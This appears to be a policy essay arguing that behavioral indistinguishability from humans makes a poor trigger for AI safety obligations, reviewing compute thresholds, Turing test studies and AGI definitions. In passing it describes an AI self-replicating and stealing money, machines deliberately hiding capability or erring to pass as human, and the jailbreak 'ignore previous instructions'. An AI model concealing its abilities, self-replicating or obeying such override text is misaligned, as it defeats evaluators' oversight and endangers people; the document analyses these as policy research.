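# Why behavioral indistinguishability is a poor trigger for safety obligations

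## Safety triggers and the argument in outline

A machine is behaviorally indistinguishable from a person when judges in a given test cannot reliably tell its behavior from a person's. The best-known test of this is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several competing definitions, most of them relative to human ability, and some rely on a test of this sort. Safety rules could also use such a test as a trigger, with precautions starting once a machine can pass for a person. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, treated the Turing test as this kind of threshold in 2023. Whether it is a good one depends on what a safety rule requires of its trigger.

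A safety obligation is a duty, set by law, contract or company policy, to take precautions against harm from an AI system. Its trigger is the observable condition that brings the duty into force. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that training-compute thresholds are now common in the regulation of advanced economies.

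Companies have bound themselves in a similar way. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. In the paper's example, X is the ability to coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Y requires that users be unable to get that coaching out of the model and that terrorists be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

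### Why a trigger is a stand-in

The ideal trigger would be the danger itself, but for severe harms, a duty that begins only once someone observes the harm comes too late. Karnofsky describes an experiment that would settle whether a model helps people without expertise produce and release a weapon. Researchers would recruit capable novices, give all of them basic equipment and a search engine, give half of them the model as well, and count how many in each group succeed at the task. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, each easier to run than the last but less closely tied to the danger. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn at which steps advice helps most. Or they can ask the model biology questions and see whether it does worse than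 an unaided person.

The compute threshold in the AI Act is an even less direct measure of risk. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in prediction), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of these correlations is perfect. Even the correlation between capabilities and risk is weakened by other factors, since the danger of a capability also depends on how many people want to abuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) nonetheless finds capabilities a useful measure for regulators because they are easier to evaluate than risk.

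Every trigger in use measures something other than danger, so that alone is no objection to an imitation test. The test's merit depends on how good a proxy for danger it is, and a proxy can fail in more than one way.

A *miss* is a dangerous system for which the trigger does not fire. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) shows how easily one could happen. An evaluator gives a model code with a known security flaw and checks whether the model can exploit it. This doesn't test whether the model can find new flaws, which may be the ability that matters. Karnofsky adds that a model can look weak simply because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools.

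A *false alarm* occurs when the trigger fires for a system that doesn't pose the danger in question. This can happen when a model has memorized similar problems from its training data. False alarms do harm, though they are easy to dismiss as a necessary part of caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, says the harms of premature regulation include compliance burdens that favor large incumbents and research that nobody ever starts. The lost research is easy to underweight because it is almost impossible to measure.

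*Lead time* is the time between when the trigger fires and when the harm becomes possible. It matters because some precautions take a long time to put in place. Karnofsky noted that, as of 2024, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also refusing a great many harmless ones, and that strong protection against the theft of weights could take long preparation. For such precautions, a trigger that fires on the day the danger arrives is hardly better than one that fails to fire. The usual remedy is to add a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near.

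### Four criteria

Heim and Koessler name six features that make training compute useful to regulators. Four of them would be virtues in any trigger, and they serve here as the criteria for a good one: it tracks the harm, it fires early enough, people can measure it, and it is hard to game. (The remaining two, that outsiders can verify compute and that it scales with a developer's budget, bear more on enforcement and fairness.)

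A safety trigger must first track the harm, because no other strength makes up for failing to do so. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky requires every proposed trigger to have a plausible threat model, an account of how a system with the capability would add to the risks society already faces if it were widely deployed without special safeguards. The damage must also be large enough to justify expensive precautions. Karnofsky's rough bar is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

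How early a trigger must fire depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues observe that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it, so obligations concerning such a model need a trigger that can fire while it is still in the laboratory. Employment policies can wait for observable effects on jobs and wages, although preparing the money and institutions for a response still takes years.

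Measurability and resistance to gaming tend to get less attention than they deserve. A developer can easily calculate training compute and estimate it before training starts, whereas a serious test of weapons expertise takes specialists and months. But a compute threshold can also be easy to stay under. *Beyond Training* cites four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for getting frontier capabilities out of a model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs instead of when it trains. Tests of ability can be gamed too. Sarma and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Metrics can also become less reliable simply because time passes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training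 compute as an example of a proxy that failed and warns that a metric which works now may not work a year later.

Heim and Koessler expect that there will often be a trade-off between two of these criteria, ease of measurement and closeness to the risk. They propose attaching light duties to crude triggers and demanding duties to precise ones, which seems right. Under their scheme, compute is a first filter that obliges a developer to notify the regulator and run tests, and the test results determine which of the more demanding safeguards the model needs. A trigger can therefore be good enough for deciding which models to test but unfit for deciding which safeguards they need.

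### An invented example

Suppose a regulator oversees 20 AI systems, 4 of them dangerous. Its trigger fires on 1 of the 4 dangerous systems and on 8 of the other 16. These numbers are invented and aren't based on any real test.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Trigger stays silent | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The trigger flags nine of the 20 systems but catches only one of the four dangerous ones. A regulator who tossed a coin for each system would on average catch two of the four and raise the same eight false alarms. Dangerous systems make up 20% of the whole group, 11% of the flagged systems and 27% of the unflagged ones, so the regulator would do better to inspect the unflagged systems.

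Neither figure is enough by itself. A trigger that fired on all 20 systems would miss no dangerous ones but would raise 16 false alarms. A trigger that fired on only one dangerous system would raise no false alarms but would miss three of the four dangerous systems. The table also leaves out timing. A correct alarm that comes a week before the harm becomes possible is too late if the precautions take a year.

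### Capability, propensity and two kinds of risk

Behavioral indistinguishability always depends on the test. The same system may fool casual judges in a short chat but not experts who have an hour, so "indistinguishable from a human" is incomplete until someone states who judged, for how long and on what tasks.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, through misuse or through the system's own actions. Examples include knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible and skill at breaking into computer networks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, names three routes from such capabilities to mass harm: malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunction.

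Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from capability, which is what it can do. A model may be able to write convincing lies but rarely do so unprompted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the two as separate objects of study. Evaluators need to know a system's capabilities to assess the hazard, and its propensities to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm.

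The distinction matters because these duties guard against two different risks. Misuse occurs when a person uses the system to carry out a harmful intention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, and the paper argues that a similar group with a capable AI adviser could do far worse. Alignment risk comes from the system's own actions when it pursues something its developers and users did not intend, such as copying itself to outside data centers and stealing money to pay for them without being asked. The two risks can overlap. The paper also discusses ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody deliberately instructed to cause harm, so the intention was human but any harmful actions would have been the agent's.

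For misuse, capability is most of what we need to know about a system, because we can assume that someone will want to misuse it. For alignment risk, propensity matters too, but capability remains a precondition, because a system that cannot replicate itself will not do so however strongly it is disposed to try. A trigger for either kind of duty can therefore reasonably start from what a system can do.

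### The argument

The case against behavioral indistinguishability as a trigger for duties of this kind runs as follows.

1. A trigger should track the ability to cause the harm it guards against.
2. Indistinguishability tracks whether judges take a system for human.
3. The two can come apart in both directions: a system can be dangerous without seeming human, and seem human without being dangerous.
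4. Better triggers exist.
5. So indistinguishability is a poor trigger for these duties.

Premise 1 has fairly wide support. *Intelligence*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, quotes the researcher Victoria Krakovna's advice to "talk about capabilities, not intelligence" when discussing AI risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want policy to depend on advances in three areas (cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research) and not on whether a system has crossed some AGI threshold. They point out that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. The premise allows a trigger to measure something other than the ability to cause harm, as long as the two are closely correlated. It applies only to duties that guard against catastrophic and alignment risk. For duties that guard against deception about who or what is speaking,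 the same reasoning may favor an imitation test. The section on matching the trigger to the duty discusses this limit, and the section on definitions of AGI examines what happens when a contract or policy ties duties to human likeness or human-level ability instead.

A defender of the indistinguishability trigger could dispute premise 2, even though it looks like a truism. They could argue that a system needs broad abilities to fool a competent judge for long, so human likeness would be evidence of much else about it. The next section, on what the ability to pass for human shows about a system, tests premise 2 against the Turing test results.

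As worded, premise 3 is too weak to support the conclusion. Smoke and fire can also occur without each other, and smoke alarms are still worth having. The premise must say that human likeness and danger occur separately often, or in the cases that matter most. Some examples suggest that each can occur without the other. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* singles out specialized biology models, which have no need to hold a conversation, as a potentially massive source of weapons risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of loss of control, because it only drives. That is human-level performance without the danger, which is close to human likeness without the danger but not the same thing. How often such gaps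 occur is an empirical question, and the sections on uneven capabilities, on autonomous replication and research acceleration, and on deception all bear on it. Deception is the hardest of these for the argument, since passing for human is itself a way of misleading someone.

Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. The obvious better trigger is a set of tests for named dangerous capabilities, which AI companies already rely on in their safety policies, but these tests have real faults. The 2025 Singapore Consensus calls the science behind them nascent and notes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that when prominent models are evaluated for risk, the developers or their contractors do the evaluating, which is a problem if the tests can be gamed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*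 (2025) rejects such tests as a primary trigger, arguing that a test for known dangers cannot catch unknown ones. A defender of the imitation test could use the same point to argue that a broad, vague test might at least catch dangers nobody thought to list.

I don't think the borrowing works.

The need for breadth is a reason to prefer a broad measure, but human likeness is only one such measure. The compute paper suggests training compute as the main trigger, with a wide suite of capability tests to recalibrate it. Compute also gives more lead time, since a developer can estimate it before training begins, while an imitation test needs a working system for judges to assess. Premise 4 is therefore fairly safe for light early duties such as notification and testing. For more burdensome duties, it depends on whether capability thresholds work well enough in practice, which is discussed in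 the section on company safety policies.

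## What passing for human measures

Imitation tests go back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a parlor game. A judge sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the judge is wrong as often as before. In the version researchers now treat as standard, a person and a machine each try to convince the judge that they are the human.

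Turing's criterion compares the machine with a human player and sets no percentage. People often credit him with a lower bar, under which a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges in five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this figure comes from his separate forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

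Turing also considered the objection that a machine might fail the test because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very unlike what a person does. He called the objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does pass. On this view, passing is sufficient but not necessary to show intelligence, which is reasonable for a philosopher who wants one clear case of a thinking machine. But if a regulator uses the test as a trigger, the developer of a system that fails carries on without the precautions, so failure has to be evidence that the system doesn't need them.

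The game also doesn't test what the players can do. They may brag about their strength or heroism, but the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing wanted to avoid penalizing a machine for doing badly in beauty contests, but the rule also lets a machine talk about breaking into a computer network without ever having to do it.

### Why a pass is a null result

In this three-party game, a machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Guessing would give it 50%, and it passes if its win rate is not reliably below that. Without the direct comparison with a person, a rate above 50% does not show that a machine does as well as a person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier two-party experiment, in which judges met one partner at a time. They took OpenAI's GPT-4 for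 human 54% of the time, but they took actual people for human more often.

"Not reliably below 50%" is an awkward standard, because an experiment can fail to find a difference for many reasons. Any machine will pass if the judges guess at random or the experimenter stops early. By the usual statistical convention, a result is reliable if luck alone would produce one that extreme less than 5% of the time. A machine that won just 6 of 20 games would therefore pass, while over 1,000 games it would need to win about 47%.

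Wellyanto and colleagues ran into this problem with their Personal Imitation Game, a harder variant in which the judge knows the person being imitated. They built an imitator of one of the paper's authors from about 434,000 private messages, and had it play against that author and his friends, without telling the friends that an AI was involved. When a friend and the machine both imitated the author, judges picked the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When the machine faced the real author, judges picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. Read literally, the criterion would therefore count the machine as passing against the real author with a win rate of 35%. Wellyanto and colleagues rightly don't claim this, and treat both rates as suggestive.

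The standard remedy is to add a control system so weak that any attentive judge should catch it. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looks for keywords such as "father" in what the user types and answers with a stock line. Judges who catch ELIZA aren't guessing at random, but they may still miss subtler differences. Jones and Bergen also found a machine that reliably won more than half its games, which is better evidence because inattentive judges don't produce that result.

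### A thousand five-minute games

Jones and Bergen released their study as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw the two conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes before giving a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

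The study compared ELIZA with three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Before the conversation started, each language model received a basic prompt, or set of instructions, to take part in a Turing test and convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also included recent news and details of the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a longer prompt with instructions to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

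| System | Prompt | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific workers | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models passed in both groups, and GPT-4.5 reliably beat the humans. With the basic prompt, both failed among the undergraduates but narrowly passed among the Prolific workers, so the result depended on who was judging, even though the instructions were much the same. GPT-4.5's pass also depended on how few games it played. It won 32 of 76 games (42%) with the Prolific workers, and the same rate over twice as many games would have been a failure.

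A 73% win rate is an odd result for a test of indistinguishability, because it means judges could tell GPT-4.5 from a person fairly well but attached the labels the wrong way round. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen explain that the game measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, and how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. Some real people fit worse than a good imitation does. The two also argue that this shouldn't count as failing, since any two humans would differ in the same way. That is reasonable, but it means that results will shift as people's expectations of machines shift, even if the machines stay the same, and a legal trigger based on the test would shift too.

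Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Another 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, a borderline statistically significant lead, while LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games among Prolific workers, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, though the drop could easily be chance. The longer study did not include the models without a persona.

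### The same model can pass and fail

The two GPT-4.5 results in the table matter most for safety triggers because the underlying model was the same in both. The persona prompt doubled its overall win rate from 36% to 73% but did not change what it knew about chemistry or could do with code. With the basic prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did reliably better than ELIZA in either group. The imitation test alone would therefore suggest, wrongly, that GPT-4o and ELIZA, a keyword-matching program, are about equally able.

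Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the pass. They say that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a good answer to the question of whether the model *can* pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen draws the narrower lesson that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take.

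Indistinguishability is a poor trigger for a regulator because the result depends on the prompt, which the regulator has to choose. If the regulator tests the product as shipped, an assistant that readily admits to being an AI will never set off the trigger, however capable it becomes, and a developer can avoid the duty just by keeping the assistant honest about what it is. If the regulator instead uses the best persona anyone can write, the result depends on the skill of the prompt writers as well as on the model, and someone may always write a better persona next month.

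In a test of whether a model passes for human, a better prompt brings out more slang. Bad prompting can distort tests for dangerous capabilities too, but in those tests a better prompt brings out more of the dangerous ability.

### What the judges went by

The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments mostly made small talk, rather than asking for sonnets, sums and chess solutions as Turing had imagined. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, emotions, humor and experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), and many judges said they just had a feeling.

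A judge who spends five minutes asking a witness about their weekend learns nothing about whether the witness can design a pathogen, so the test is uninformative about dangerous abilities. Worse, displaying such an ability can cause a machine to fail. Among the most accurate verdicts were those that judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something, so a machine with encyclopedic knowledge has to hide it to pass.

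In one of the sample exchanges in Turing's paper, a judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing later explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A very capable machine can therefore win by keeping evidence of its capability out of the transcript.

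Jones and Bergen resist the idea that the models won by cheap tricks. In a three-party game, a machine that passes has to seem more human than about half of the real people it plays against. Slips of style can lose it the game, they argue, but style can't win the game by itself. ELIZA's results support them. A system that passes must follow an open-ended conversation, stay in character and cope with questions nobody prepared it for, and no machine had managed this in a standard three-party test before. A pass is therefore real evidence of conversational skill. It is much weaker evidence of anything else, and the persona results show that a *failure* isn't good evidence even about conversation. (Whether skill at this game amounts to skill at deceit is a question for the section on deception.)

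### Differences that judges overlook

When a judge can't tell two texts apart, the texts may really be alike, or the judge may be missing something. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues set out to separate these two explanations in *Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026). They collected written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5. They kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't rely on mistakes in the reasoning. Each of 3,824 people then read one human answer and one machine answer, and tried to pick out either the human's or the AI's.

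People got worse at telling AI answers from human ones as the models improved. Zhao and colleagues measured performance with a sensitivity score. A score of zero means guessing, and an unbiased judge who scores 2 is right about 84% of the time. With GPT-4's answers, people scored 1.36 when they had to find the AI and 1.10 when they had to find the human. With GPT-5's answers, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27.

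The texts still differed, though. A simple statistical model using a dozen features, such as length, typos and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 also did well as a judge, scoring above 2 on both tasks. Human judges still gave weight to length, which had helped identify GPT-4 but no longer worked. Frequent chatbot users did better at finding the AI's answer, apparently because they had learned the newer clues.

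These were single written answers, not conversations, and nobody had asked the models to pass for human, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to a Turing test with a persona. But in that test too, "indistinguishable" can describe a limit of the judge as easily as a property of the machine. Lay judges are unreliable, and their reliability changes from one generation of models to the next. Replacing them with AI judges might not help. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 both at writing like a person and at detecting machine-written text, and if detection keeps improving along with imitation, a trigger that relied on AI judges might never fire.

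### Two philosophical objections

Philosophers disagreed about what passing would show long before any machine could pass. The best-known counterexample, from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is a machine that passes by looking up its replies. Two people typing for an hour can produce only a finite number of different conversations, so Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say to each remark. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next line. After the judge answers, the machine picks again from the conversations that still match. The same method would work for a longer test if the programmers made a longer list.

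This machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. The machine is possible only in principle, because there are 10^300 ways to string together a hundred words from a vocabulary of a thousand, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. That is enough for Block to show that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. Block also holds that a machine with its own general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, even if people programmed it.

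For safety purposes, the content of a machine's replies matters more than whether the machine thinks. A list that held correct instructions for making a nerve agent would be as dangerous as a chemist willing to explain the process. Aunt Bertha's list could pass the test for an hour without containing anything a terrorist could use, so its pass would be a false alarm. Another list could be full of weapons advice and pass just as well, and the judge would call both human.

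Block also complains that judges err in both directions. Some are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the program he had written. Others may be chauvinists who reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought is "machinish". In Jones and Bergen's transcripts, many of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't match their idea of an AI. One judge didn't think an AI would be so rude.

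The psychologist Robert French made the opposite objection, that the test is too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), French accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argues that the test detects only *human* intelligence. A judge can ask what French calls subcognitive questions, which draw on associations people have without noticing them, such as how well a made-up word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. People give broadly similar answers because they have lived similar lives in similar bodies. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French argues that such questions can even reveal physical differences between the candidates. French therefore concludes that a computer that has not experienced the world as people do will always fail the test, however intelligent it is.

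Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with a program that had no body or life history but produced humanlike answers by counting how often words occurred together across some 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, a rejoinder from French's side, reported that the program failed even on simple questions of this type because it could not take into account context or how concepts relate to one another. The rejoinder added that a clever judge would still catch a program that could answer many such questions.

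Language models have since made the general idea behind Turney's reply look much more plausible than that program did. In Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because models learn from so much text describing what it's like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face. French's prediction doesn't hold for ordinary judges with fifteen minutes, but it may still hold for the rigorous test French had in mind, since Zhao and colleagues found differences in the text that most people overlook.

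Either way, French's main complaint still stands. *Peeking behind the screen* calls the standard test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to measure machine intelligence in general. A safety rule based on that test could miss a capable machine that fails it merely because the machine is unlike us.

### Would a harder test do better?

A defender of the indistinguishability trigger can reply that all these results come from a weak version of the test, short chats between strangers with nothing at stake, and that nobody would write that version into law. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest several ways to make the test harder.

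A conversation of several hours would better estimate how well a model would do at long-running social engineering, in which an attacker gradually talks people into handing over money or access. It would also require the machine to remember what it had said and stay consistent with it. Jones and Bergen also propose paying judges for correct answers and letting them practice with feedback. Payment would show whether the judges in existing studies didn't try hard enough, and practice would show whether people can learn to detect a machine.

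Expert judges would show whether *anyone* can reliably tell a model from a human. In Jones and Bergen's data, knowing about language models didn't consistently help, and tactics seemed to matter more. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, a trick such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges did this, but experts would do it in every game. That would make the trigger worse in one respect, because a model vulnerable to jailbreaks would fail the imitation test and so wouldn't trigger the duty. Such a model is more dangerous to release, since similar tricks can get harmful answers out of it.

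Another option is to use judges who know the person being imitated. The friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' study noticed that the machine overused emojis, repeated itself and let an insult pass when the real author would have pushed back. This kind of test also requires intimate knowledge of one person's life. The imitator achieved its results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an already old Google model, plus an archive of messages and a long prompt, so a good result reflects the archive more than the model's wider abilities.

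These changes would all make a pass harder to get and so more informative. A machine that fooled motivated experts for a whole day would need a good memory, consistency and wide competence, so the defender is right that human likeness of that kind would be evidence of much else. But the same changes would make a failure less informative, because a longer and more searching test gives the examiners more chances to identify the machine, even if only because it answers too fast or knows too much. The regulator would get fewer false alarms and more misses. The next two sections cover whether such a test could also trigger obligations early enough.

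The most substantial revision changes what the machine has to do. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI test. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate doesn't know about in advance, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

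Ng's test brings back the practical demonstrations that Turing ruled out. It also keeps the original game's best feature, the judge's freedom to ask for anything, which prevents developers from tuning their models to a published list of questions. Ng's purpose is to deflate hype about AGI, not to trigger safety duties, but a regulator would learn far more about a system from this test than from small talk, because it drops the imitation. Ng remarks that in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing test, fooling the judges required faking human typing errors, perhaps even more than it required intelligence. In Ng's test the computer has no reason to fake anything, because the judge assesses the work instead of guessing who did it. The test therefore measures human parity, and anyone who uses it to defend the indistinguishability trigger has given up the claim that being indistinguishable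 from a person is what matters.

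## Definitions of AGI and the duties attached to them

The term "AGI" covers three separate ideas. *Imitation* is being taken for human. *Human parity* is doing a stated task as well as a stated group of people, whether or not in a human way. *Generality* is the range of tasks a system can do. Ng calls his proposal a test for AGI although nobody taking it pretends to be human, while other people use the term for a machine that wins Turing's game. A duty that begins "when AGI arrives" means little until someone decides which of the three ideas it depends on and what level is enough.

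### Imitation, parity and generality

The exact standard for imitation is a win rate not reliably below 50% in the three-party Turing test. *Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), carefully defines performance and generality. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a "Competent" system does a task at least as well as the median skilled adult. It defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance.

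AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, has only parity. Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task, but it can't hold a conversation. The ChatGPT of 2023 had generality without parity. It could attempt almost any written task, but on most it only matched or slightly beat an unskilled person. Breadth didn't make such models humanlike either, since GPT-4o with a basic prompt passed for human no more often than ELIZA. Real systems with only imitation are harder to find, because the machines that have passed the standard test are language models, which can do many other things passably. Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha machine would have only imitation, because it can do nothing but chat.

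Morris and colleagues combine performance and generality in a grid. The last column describes September 2023 and is long out of date, but the levels are still useful.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
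| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Rival definitions of AGI correspond to very different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, meant something like level 1. Shane Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits level 2. OpenAI's definition fits level 4. A law that applied "at AGI" could therefore take effect when a system matches an unskilled person, or only when it matches the top 1% of skilled people.

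That gap matters because Morris and colleagues expect different risks at different levels. They think most risk below Expert comes from what people do with the system. They expect the risk of a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a mistaken goal mainly at levels 4 and 5. A trigger at level 4 would therefore come too late for much of the misuse. A lower trigger wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a general rating describes performance on *most* tasks, and a system can be far better at a few. For example, they describe a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

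"Levels of AGI" rejects the Turing test as a definition of AGI. Language models had already passed some versions of the test by 2023, and the paper argues that it often shows how easy people are to fool.

### Two ways to define human level

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This comes closer than most definitions to describing something dangerous, since it includes autonomy, and since AI research and computer security are both paid work. But virologists and security researchers make up a tiny share of the workforce, so a system could outperform all of them well before it outperformed people at most jobs, and until then the definition would not trigger any obligations. Morris and colleagues also object that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, and legal or ethical obstacles can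 delay deployment even when the system is able to do the work.

The other approach compares the machine with a person instead of the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Bengio, who treated the Turing test as a threshold in 2023, is a co-author. The paper adapts the tests psychologists use on people to machines. The tests cover ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

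GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. The same model, when given a persona, passed for human in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games. So GPT-5 met the usual standard for imitation when it was little more than halfway to this standard for parity. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, but the example shows that the two measures can give different results for the same system.

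The AGI score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would make a poor safety trigger for a different reason. It measures abilities that well-educated people commonly have, and most well-educated people can't engineer a virus. Neither a perfect score nor a mediocre one would show whether a system could. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer the score as a danger signal, and they separately define several other kinds of AI, including AI that can create a pandemic pathogen, AI that can keep itself running indefinitely and AI that can do all of AI research unaided. Such systems, they note, can arrive before or after AGI. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory.

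*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging claims about AGI, finds this definition ambiguous. The definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test with one prompt and mostly failed it with another, so whether a system qualifies can depend on whether such performance counts.

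### The case that AGI is already here

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego think the argument over when AGI will arrive is already out of date. In a commentary for the journal Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. (Their co-author Leon Bergen isn't the Bergen of the Turing test studies.)

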